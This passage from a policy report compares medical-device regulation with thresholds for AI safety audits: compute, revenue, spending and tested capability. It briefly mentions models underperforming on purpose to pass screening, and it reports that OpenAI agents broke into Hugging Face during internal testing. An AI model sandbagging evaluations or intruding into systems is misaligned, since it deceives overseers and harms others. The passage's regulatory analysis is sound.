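| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days | On time in 70 of 71 decisions |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days, or 320 with an outside advisory committee | 320 days on average without a committee |

Most facilities also pay $13,785 a year to register.

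The averages are longer than the targets because the targets don't count the time the FDA spends waiting for a company to answer questions. Premarket applications without a committee spent an average of 171 days with the FDA and 149 with the company. The fastest fifth took 196 days or less, and the slowest fifth took about 463 days or more.

Few medical devices go through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency received 90 applications for premarket approval or a major change to an approved device, compared with 4,151 applications for 510(k) clearance and 69 De Novo requests.

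### The same evidence for a smaller fee

A startup that makes a heart valve needs the same kind of evidence as a multinational. But if its annual sales are $100 million or less, it pays a quarter of the standard application fee. A company with revenue of $30 million or less can also have the fee waived for its first premarket approval, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA User Fees 2026*. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a fact sheet on a draft agreement about future fees, puts the share of applicants that qualify as small at 51% for 510(k) clearance and 81% for De Novo requests.

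The discount covers very little of the cost of approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for premarket approval. The discount on premarket approval is about $478,000, or 0.6% of that cost. The survey is old and companies reported their own costs, but even if the true cost were a tenth as high, the discount would cover only about 6% of it.

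Advice may be worth more to a small company. Before applying, any company can send the FDA questions about its planned tests and get written answers, usually within 70 days. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA received more of these requests (4,502) than applications for 510(k) clearance. Under the draft agreement, some first requests would cost $2,000 from October 2027, and the FDA would deduct that amount from the later application fee.

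A discount could help AI developers more, because the auditor's fee is a much larger share of their total audit cost. In the middle estimate for a basic AAL-1 audit, the fee was $0.64 million of the $1.3 million total. Cutting it by three-quarters would reduce the developer's total cost by 37%, although someone else would have to pay the auditor the difference.

### The first device of a new type waits longest

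The economist Ariel Stern examined 847 high-risk devices of 249 types that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA approved. The first device of each type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first one of that type submitted after its approval. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. New drugs show the opposite pattern, with slightly faster approval for the first of a kind. The most detailed account of the study is in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), and a later version appeared as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017).

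The delay seems to come mainly from uncertainty about which tests to run and how to present the results. Stern found little support for the idea that reviewers need the time to understand a new technology. Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function, such as stents and pacemakers, each containing several of the FDA's official types. The first device of an official type waited 5.3 to 7.2 months longer even if the FDA had already approved something that worked in much the same way.

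Published guidance appears to shorten the wait for approval. Stern looked at four cases in which the FDA issued guidance on what applications for certain heart devices should contain. Approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41%, compared with similar devices that had no guidance. However, only 15 of the applications came after the guidance, and the FDA may have written it for devices whose reviews were about to get faster anyway.

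Small companies were less common among pioneers than among later entrants in Stern's data on heart devices. Stern counted a company as financially constrained if it was privately held, had annual revenue of no more than $500 million and did not belong to a larger company. Such companies made between 6.9% and 17.2% of the first devices of a type and between 14.3% and 23.0% of the later devices, depending on how Stern treated companies that larger firms went on to buy. The samples were small enough that the gap could be due to chance, and the data leave out devices that companies abandoned before approval. Small companies may also avoid pioneering for reasons other than the delay, so we don't know how much of the gap the delay explains.

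In return for the wait, a pioneer had an average of 3.8 years as the only approved device of its type. An AI developer can't expect such a long lead, so a seven-month delay would hurt it more.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a device's class

If strict review keeps companies out, more should enter when it is relaxed. Rogers tested this with device types that the FDA moved to a lower class between 1980 and 2015. For each type, Rogers compared the change in patents, new companies, prices and injuries with the change for similar types whose class had stayed the same. The comparison types came from three groups: those with similar earlier records, those for similar medical problems, and those that the FDA reclassified only later.

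| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Companies new to medical devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Established companies entering the type | Up about fivefold | No clear change |
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change | Hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

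The 600% increase is from a very low base. Before the change, a typical class III device type attracted about one new company every ten years, and afterward it attracted about seven. Established companies also benefited. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responds to an earlier version of the study, notes that only about 30% of the additional devices came from new entrants.

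After devices moved from class III to class II, the companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more new devices, compared with 50% more for the most experienced. Knowing how to get through a review therefore gives incumbents an advantage, which simpler rules reduce.

The price result is less certain than it appears in the table. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures. When human experts did the matching instead, the estimated fall in price was only 14%.

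Injuries fell when devices moved to class I, which seems odd. Rogers's main explanation is that companies became easier to sue. In the 1990s, clearance gave many class II devices some legal protection, which they lost in class I. Large companies, which had the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones, which could avoid large payouts through bankruptcy. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such protection to lose, safety did not change.

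The evidence on moving from class III to class II is less reassuring. Rogers had only 12 cases, and the preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalizations that could have been due to chance. The FDA had chosen these types because it thought lighter rules would be enough, so the results are weak evidence about devices it considers too risky to move. Among the chosen types, older ones did better. Rogers estimates that moving a type out of class III starts to improve safety only when the type is about 30 years old, and moving one out of class II only at about 63 years.

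Strict testing also has benefits that a count of new companies leaves out. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared American and European device rules and found signs that the stricter American testing produced valuable information about quality.

### Can weak evidence pass from one device to the next?

Critics of 510(k) clearance argue that comparing a device with an older one does not prove that either is safe. Suppose device A went on sale before 1976 and was never tested in a clinical trial. Regulators clear device B because it resembles A, then clear device C because it resembles B. C may differ a great deal from A, and possibly none of the three has been tested in a trial. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, judged the process insufficient to assure safety.

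Diana Zuckerman, a critic of the process, adds in *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI* that the FDA's 510(k) fees are too low to pay for a review that is both thorough and fast. Trunzo (2025), writing for AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, replies that fees give the FDA more resources for thorough and consistent reviews and have never guaranteed approval.

Trunzo's reply is about money and doesn't address the chain of comparisons. A better defense is that years of ordinary use are evidence too. If thousands of patients have used a device and doctors know how it fails, a new trial of a close copy may reveal little. Rogers's findings support this for old, well-understood types of device. The argument is much weaker for a device that has a short record or differs from its predecessor in an important way.

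AI auditors might take the same shortcut and check only what has changed since the last audited model, because that would be cheaper. But small changes add up. If each new model is 10% more capable than the one before, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as capable as the original, so auditors would still need to measure every model against a fixed limit. The shortcut would also favor incumbents, because an entrant has no audited model of its own to compare with and can't inspect a rival's secret one.

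### Europe ran short of assessors

In Europe, the maker of a higher-risk device hires a notified body, a private organization that a national authority has approved to assess devices. This is closer to the Illinois audit than the FDA's arrangement is, because the company chooses and pays its own assessor.

The EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017, which began to apply in 2021. The notified bodies that assess devices had to qualify again under the new rules, and far fewer were ready than had worked under the old ones. Devices already on sale also needed new certificates, so assessors had to divide their time between old products and new ones. The EU has extended the transition deadlines several times because notified bodies still lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*.

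The extensions kept useful devices available, but they mainly helped established companies, which could keep selling older products while they waited for new certificates. A startup with its first product had nothing to sell until an assessor was free.

Small makers also faced higher costs. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a 2021 Czech study, reports that an assessment under the old rules cost 150,000 to 600,000 koruna, or very roughly $7,000 to $28,000. The study identified the duty to supply clinical data as a greater concern and warned that some small companies might leave the medical market. For medical software, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software as a Medical Device* found that not knowing the rules could itself keep companies out, especially startups.

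*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out that much of the evidence that delays reduced innovation comes from companies describing their own difficulties. It also describes a 2026 economic model based on patents. A patent's term starts at filing, so time spent waiting for an assessment uses up years of protection. The model estimates that adding three years to patents on class III devices would increase development effort for the European market by about 13%. This supports the idea that delays reduce innovation, but it is a modeled estimate, not a count of products that companies abandoned.

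On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying its medical device rules, which its own evaluation had found caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026)). The proposal would set time limits for assessments (Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Regulations* (2025)) and put some products, notably software, in lower risk classes, leaving notified bodies, which assess devices, with less to check (Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*). A separate draft regulation covers these bodies' timelines and price quotations (Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*).

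In March 2026 the main proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council. The law firm Covington had expected no changes to take effect before the end of 2026.

### Applying this to AI audits

Illinois exempts a developer with $400 million in revenue from the audit, even if its model is as dangerous as one from a company twice its size. Under a system like the FDA's, both models would need the same audit and the smaller developer would pay a lower fee. A harmless model would need no audit even if the largest developer had built it, which would leave auditors more time for dangerous ones.

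Such a system would be harder on small developers of dangerous models than the Illinois exemption is, since they would still have to prepare evidence and wait for the result. It is the better choice if the main concern is catastrophic harm, because the people at risk are no safer when the developer is small.

Stern's results suggest that the first companies to go through an AI audit will spend the most time working out what auditors want. In Illinois those companies will be incumbents, because of the revenue threshold. Entrants that pass $500 million in revenue later could have an easier time, but only if the state or the auditors publish what they learned. Otherwise only the incumbents and their auditors will have that knowledge. An entrant with an unusual kind of model could still be delayed as the first companies were, so it would benefit from being able to ask about the tests before gathering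 evidence for the wrong ones.

Illinois could face a shortage like Europe's, because its audit duty begins in January 2028 whether or not there are enough qualified auditors. If there are too few, they may prefer large clients that will come back every year with several models. The shortage would do less damage than it did in Europe, because Illinois lets developers release a model before its audit. If a law required an audit before release, a shortage could keep an entrant out of the market even if it could easily afford the fee.

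Sorting AI models into classes would be much harder than sorting devices. A pacemaker has one intended use, so the FDA can list the ways it might fail and decide how serious they are. The same general-purpose model may help one person write a letter and another attack a power grid, so regulators would have to classify it by what it can do, which is difficult to measure.

Models also change too fast for the FDA's method of lowering a device type's class as experience with it builds up. Rogers's safety thresholds are 30 and 63 years, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Even devices change often after approval. Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities* counts 41 new premarket approvals in 2025 and 2,210 approved changes to existing ones. An AI audit law would need clear rules on which updates require a new audit, and a small developer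 could find frequent repeat audits harder to afford than the first one.

The FDA can also learn from injuries, because a faulty device usually harms one patient at a time and hospitals report the harm. AI regulators can't wait for a series of catastrophes to find out which models belong in the highest class.

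## Which measure should decide who is audited?

AI regulators need a measure they can apply before a model has hurt anyone. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the developer's spending, its revenue, its number of users, and what its models can do in tests. Tested capability is the best guide to danger but the hardest to determine early. Revenue and spending are better guides to whether a company can afford an audit than to whether it needs one.

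| Measure | Does it track danger? | Does it spare small firms? | Can a developer know it before release? | How easily can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well each year | Mostly, but less as computing gets cheaper | Yes, even before training | Fairly easily, unless the counting rules are strict |
| Development spending | Roughly | Yes, if the line is high | Yes | With some effort, by moving costs between companies |
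| Revenue | Poorly | Yes | Yes, but a newcomer has none | With some effort, and at the price of lost sales |
| Number of users | Only for harm that grows with use | Yes | No | Easily, and nobody can count the users of open weights |
| Tested capability | Best of the five | No | Only late in training or afterward | By testing carelessly, or if the model underperforms on purpose |

The number of users matters for some kinds of harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on. An attack that made it malfunction could do damage across the economy even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The European Commission's research arm has studied a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization,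 risk evaluation* (2025). But a biological weapon takes only one malicious user, and a new model has no users until its release. The number of users is therefore a poor measure for deciding who is audited when the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

### How to count training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

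Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI lists the same figure, which is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The main advantage of using compute is that a developer can do this calculation while still planning the training run.

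Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about a third of the EU threshold.

The formula covers a single training run, but a finished model usually depends on other work too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the computing a developer uses in a project, including failed attempts, machine-generated training data and any stronger "teacher" model whose outputs are used to train the new one (distillation). DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of the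 teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation, but Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions a loophole.

They would make two exceptions:

- **Open resources from others.** A developer would not count the computing behind a model or dataset that someone else had released for free. It would count its own recent releases, for example from the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.
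- **Work that only reduces risk.** Filtering dangerous material out of the data or testing for national security risks would not count, so no developer could get below the threshold by cutting back on safety.

Casper and colleagues would also set separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can exchange one for the other. For example, a developer could pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no computing, instead of generating it by machine, which takes a lot of computing but little money. Developers could use reasonable estimates, but they would have to produce an itemized report that an auditor could check.

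These rules would make cheating harder, but a small developer near the threshold might have to keep detailed records just to prove it was exempt. The rules also wouldn't settle Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about what to count if a model keeps learning after release, or if one AI model discovers a more efficient design for the next. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

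### The European and American thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but does not need a yearly audit. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations.

The most detailed public count, from Epoch AI, stops in mid-2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25, from 12 developers. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. It gives no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out.

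Only forecasts are available for later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. Its central projection rises to more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

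The number of developers is harder to update. In August 2026 the European Commission asked more than 30 providers of general-purpose models for information, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, and receiving a request does not prove that a company had crossed the threshold.

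Outsiders often can't check whether a model is above a compute threshold. When a developer doesn't publish enough details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. A regulator would need the developer's own records to apply such a threshold reliably.

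Evidence from December 2026 suggests that the American threshold is already too high to identify every frontier model. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. These figures include the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. Under the state laws, a model at or below 10^26 is not a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one larger model, and a commenter on the post thinks its biggest models probably exceed the threshold. But a new company that trained only models like the smaller ones would not face the Illinois audit, however much it earned.

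The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs has the opposite problem. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 used the same threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected again in November because smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb. The same article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, 100 times the threshold.

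That comparison exaggerates the gap if many of the best Claude models used less than 10^26. But Sacks is probably right that more startups will cross 10^25 as computing gets cheaper. Moving the threshold can't solve both problems, because a threshold low enough to catch efficient frontier models will also catch many ordinary ones.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress in AI to such improvements. If training became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and would drop below the EU threshold soon afterward. The threshold would then no longer trigger any obligations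 for the developer, even though the danger would be the same.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering, and answers better when given more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26. Developers can even run hundreds of small models together as a team. None of this computing counts toward a training threshold.

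Distillation and fine-tuning let a company build on training that someone else paid for. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, describe a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's open-weight models on reasoning written by a stronger DeepSeek model. They estimate that the last training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost close to $1 billion.

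A law must specify whether the compute used to train a model counts toward the total of a company that later modifies it. If it does, a startup could become a frontier developer by spending $1,000. If it doesn't, someone could strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and have almost no compute to report. California's vetoed SB 1047 tried to solve this with a second, lower threshold for further work on a model that was already covered. Epoch AI expects modified versions to escape separate regulation in Europe unless they significantly change the original's risks.

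DeepSeek also shows how quickly a developer can catch up with less computing. It built its reasoning model, R1, on V3. Epoch AI (2026) reports that open-weight models such as R1 were closing the gap with American frontier models released only months earlier. Even if the full project took three times as much computing as V3's main training run, the total would be just under 10^25. This shows that a model can come close to the frontier while staying below both thresholds. It doesn't prove that a company with a $20 million budget could do the same, because DeepSeek has a wealthy parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

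### The case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault of the venture capital firm a16z argue that a law meant for large companies should use a revenue threshold. To compete, an AI startup has to spend heavily on training long before it has many customers, so a threshold based on compute or training cost can cover startups that lawmakers want to spare. Even a training-cost threshold of $100 million could cover them, depending on which costs regulators count. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. If regulators include those earlier costs, many more models exceed the threshold.

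Cost is also hard to assign. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another company spent $40 million training, it isn't obvious whether the first company's cost should count as $10 million or $50 million. Companies already record their revenue, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

a16z invests in AI startups, so it stands to profit from exemptions for them. The post has a disclaimer saying that it gives the authors' views and not the firm's. But they are right that revenue is easier to measure than training cost and closer to ability to pay.

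The level of the threshold matters too. Appenzeller and Perault consider a proposed $5 million threshold in Colorado too low, and mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion more favorably. Epoch AI put the combined annual revenues of AI companies in 2025 at tens of billions of dollars. A $100 billion threshold would therefore have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic and covered only very large companies, such as Google, that also sell other products.

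The main objection to using revenue is that a small developer is not necessarily a safe one. Appenzeller and Perault criticize compute and cost as poor proxies for harm, but revenue is a worse proxy. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous if its developer has never sold anything. A small developer may also have fewer safety staff and weaker protection against theft.

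A revenue test can also delay audits. Illinois uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that released its first frontier model in January 2028 and earned $5 billion that year would not meet the revenue condition until January 2029. The audit duty would start 90 days later, about 15 months after the release.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI. For example, the rules could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten companies at the frontier.

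One argument for auditing whole companies compares AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole of a bank because it can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. An auditor who examined one AI model at a time could miss that the developer guards an important algorithm badly, has hired a saboteur or uses a flawed model to monitor its own security.

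A company's spending also changes more slowly than its technology, so lawmakers wouldn't have to update the threshold as often. Spending is easier to understand than training compute, and a spending threshold can cover a company that has no customers. A developer might try to split its research among several legal entities, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of evasion would be obvious among so few companies.

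A $1 billion threshold misses dangerous models from companies that spend less. The well-funded entrant in the earlier cost estimates, with its $500 million budget, would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers behind the frontier, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those developers.

A law could also combine measures, for example by covering a company only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spends more than a set amount each year. Illinois has a similar combination but uses revenue instead of spending. Requiring both conditions limits the number of audits, but a company can avoid an audit by staying below either threshold. A law that applied when a developer met either condition would be harder to evade but would cover more companies.

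### Testing for danger directly

A capability trigger would require an audit if tests showed that a model could do something dangerous, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would cover a dangerous model even if the developer had built it very cheaply, and it would exempt harmless models, including those from large companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise three problems with this approach:

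- A developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring on an audit.
- Some dangers may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.
- Experts still disagree about which behaviors are dangerous and how to test for them.

The first problem is the easiest to fix. A law could require outside testing for every developer above a fairly low compute or spending threshold, so that a developer couldn't avoid the audit by not looking for dangerous capabilities. Screening that used $40,000 of computing, the cost of one run of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, would take 0.2% of a $20 million annual budget, compared with 6.5% for a mid-priced AAL-1 audit. Staff time and specialized tests for dangerous capabilities would add to that, but screening could still cost much less than an audit.

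The other two problems are harder. A quick screening test can miss abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and a model may underperform on purpose. Regulators could partly compensate by setting a low threshold for requiring an audit and sending doubtful cases to an auditor. More models would then need an audit than necessary, and the cost would be hardest on small developers.

Lawmakers must also choose between a fixed standard and a relative one. The one-year limit in Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier model is relative. It keeps the number of audits manageable because older models drop out as the leaders improve. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. A fixed standard is therefore safer, although more developers will reach it every year.

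### Three hard cases

Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year and has trained a powerful model that only its own staff use. Illinois would not require an audit because the lab has no revenue. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover the lab, and so would a compute threshold if its training run was large enough.

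Such a lab can be dangerous before it releases anything. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and 虎嗅网's article argues that the attack shows a gap in European law. Spending is the best measure here because a regulator can check it without waiting for a release. Screening tests required only before a release would never apply to this lab, so it should have to test its strongest internal model at fixed intervals, such as every six months.

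A nonprofit that releases open weights may have little money and no idea how many people use its model. It may also have used less than 10^25 operations to train it, especially if it started from another organization's model. If the model is dangerous, only a capability test is likely to show it. The test has to come before release, because the nonprofit can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

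A revenue threshold can treat a nonprofit and a startup with the same funding differently. Donations count as revenue in a nonprofit's accounts, as they did in METR's tax filing, but investors' money does not count as revenue for a startup. If a law used the accounting definition, a nonprofit with $600 million in donations could exceed the Illinois revenue threshold while a startup that had raised $600 million from investors stayed below it. A threshold based on annual spending would treat the two alike.

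An audit rule that exempted foreign companies would put domestic entrants at a disadvantage. Five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list were based outside the United States: Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows.

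A regulator may be unable to check a foreign company's computing records or accounts, and it has little power over a company with no local staff or assets. But anyone can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's help, so a capability test is the most practical measure for foreign models of this kind. The test can't replace an audit, because it doesn't reveal the developer's internal practices, but it can show governments and businesses that a model is dangerous. For closed models, a government can require the developer to cooperate as a condition of access to its market.

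### Danger for the duty, size for the bill

Since each measure is good at a different job, a law should use several:

| Decision | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take a screening test? | Training compute or annual spending, whichever brings the developer in | Developers know both early, and a cheap test does little harm if the threshold is too low |
| Who needs an audit? | Tested capability | It is the best guide to danger |
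| Who pays, and how much routine paperwork is due? | Revenue and annual spending | Together they show what a developer can afford |

The screening thresholds would still miss some efficient models, so the regulator would need the power to add a developer when there is good evidence of danger. The European Commission already has a similar power to designate a model as a systemic risk without being notified by the provider.

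Under this arrangement, the largest AI developers would nearly always need audits, because they build the most capable models. But a developer with a $20 million budget would also need one if its model failed the screening test. The audit would cost about $1.3 million at the middle AAL-1 estimate, so the developer might have to abandon the model unless someone else paid most of the bill.

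## How can audit duties grow with the developer?

A law can impose all its duties at once when a developer crosses a threshold, or add them in stages as the developer grows. Adding them in stages gives companies less reason to stay small. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, has three tiers of duties, and its audits would cost little compared with what the audited companies spend. But a developer that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, which requires no audit.

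### The cost of crossing a line

A notch is a sudden jump in cost at a threshold. Suppose a law requires every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to adopt a safety framework, undergo an audit and hire extra staff. These cost $4 million a year, and each extra dollar of revenue brings in 20 cents of profit.

| Annual revenue | Profit before the duties | Cost of the duties | Profit after the duties |
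|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| $505 million | $101 million | $4 million | $97 million |
| $520 million | $104 million | $4 million | $100 million |
| $600 million | $120 million | $4 million | $116 million |

A developer with $505 million in revenue makes $3 million less than one that stopped at $500 million, and it doesn't catch up until its revenue reaches $520 million. The width of this zone is the added cost divided by the profit margin:

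$4 million ÷ 0.20 = $20 million

If the only cost were a $1.3 million audit (the middle estimate for AAL-1), the zone would be $6.5 million wide. With the full $4 million cost and a 5% margin, it would be $80 million wide. Companies are therefore most tempted to stay small when their margins are thin and many duties start at the same threshold.

Lawmakers can reduce the jump by splitting it into steps. Suppose the same duties start one at a time, at $200 million, $300 million, $400 million and $500 million in revenue, and each costs $1 million. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds needs only $5 million more in revenue to return to its previous profit. If companies are spread evenly by size, the same number will profit more by staying below a threshold, but each will give up a quarter as much revenue on average, so the total loss falls by three-quarters. However, developers with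 revenue between $200 million and $500 million will have costs that they would avoid under a single threshold.

A phase-in spreads the jump over time. The developer might pay $1 million in its first year above the line, $2 million in the second, $3 million in the third and $4 million a year after that. A company growing by 50% a year would have revenue of about $1.7 billion by the time it paid the full amount. A company that had stopped growing would benefit less, because it would soon owe the full $4 million every year.

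A law can also wait until a company has exceeded the threshold for several years in a row. One unusually good year then doesn't trigger the audit duties, but a company can restart the count on purpose. Under a three-year rule, a developer with $510 million in revenue could hold its third-year revenue to $500 million. It would lose $2 million in profit and avoid $12 million in costs over the next three years. A three-year delay might be acceptable for routine paperwork, but AI develops too fast for the audit of a dangerous model to wait that long.

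### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known study of a notch is *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen. It examines French labor laws, many of which applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. A firm that reached that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and faced stricter rules on mass layoffs.

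Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms just below 50 employees than just above. Using a model of the economy in which better managers run larger firms, they calculated that a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor would produce this pattern. They estimated the loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages were slow to fall, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

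The gap at 50 employees is clear in the data, but the estimated loss depends heavily on the model's assumptions about wages. Some firms may also have lied about their size. In 2022 the economists Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared the staff numbers firms gave the tax authorities with payroll records. The gap was much smaller in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms grew past 50 employees but reported fewer than they had. If so, the law reduced growth less than the model implies, but more firms evaded it.

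France later softened its thresholds. Since 2020, many duties based on staff numbers have applied only after a firm has reached the threshold for five calendar years in a row. If the firm falls below the threshold for a year, the count restarts.

An AI audit should discourage growth less than the French rules did. Much of the cost of those rules rose with the number of workers, so a firm couldn't escape it by growing, but an audit's fixed cost soon becomes small relative to sales when a developer's sales are multiplying. Misreporting could be the bigger problem for AI, because a developer near a spending threshold could, at no cost, label some of its AI research as ordinary software work.

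### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It divides these developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
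| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The duties above, plus a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration with the Commerce Department, and regular summaries of the risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All the duties above, plus a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO, which must report at least every six months |

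A developer must meet both financial conditions to enter either upper tier. The totals include its affiliates, and the developer recalculates them on the first day of each month.

The compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois audit. The IVO's job is harder because it must judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the tiers make good use of scarce effort by reserving this more laborious check for the largest developers.

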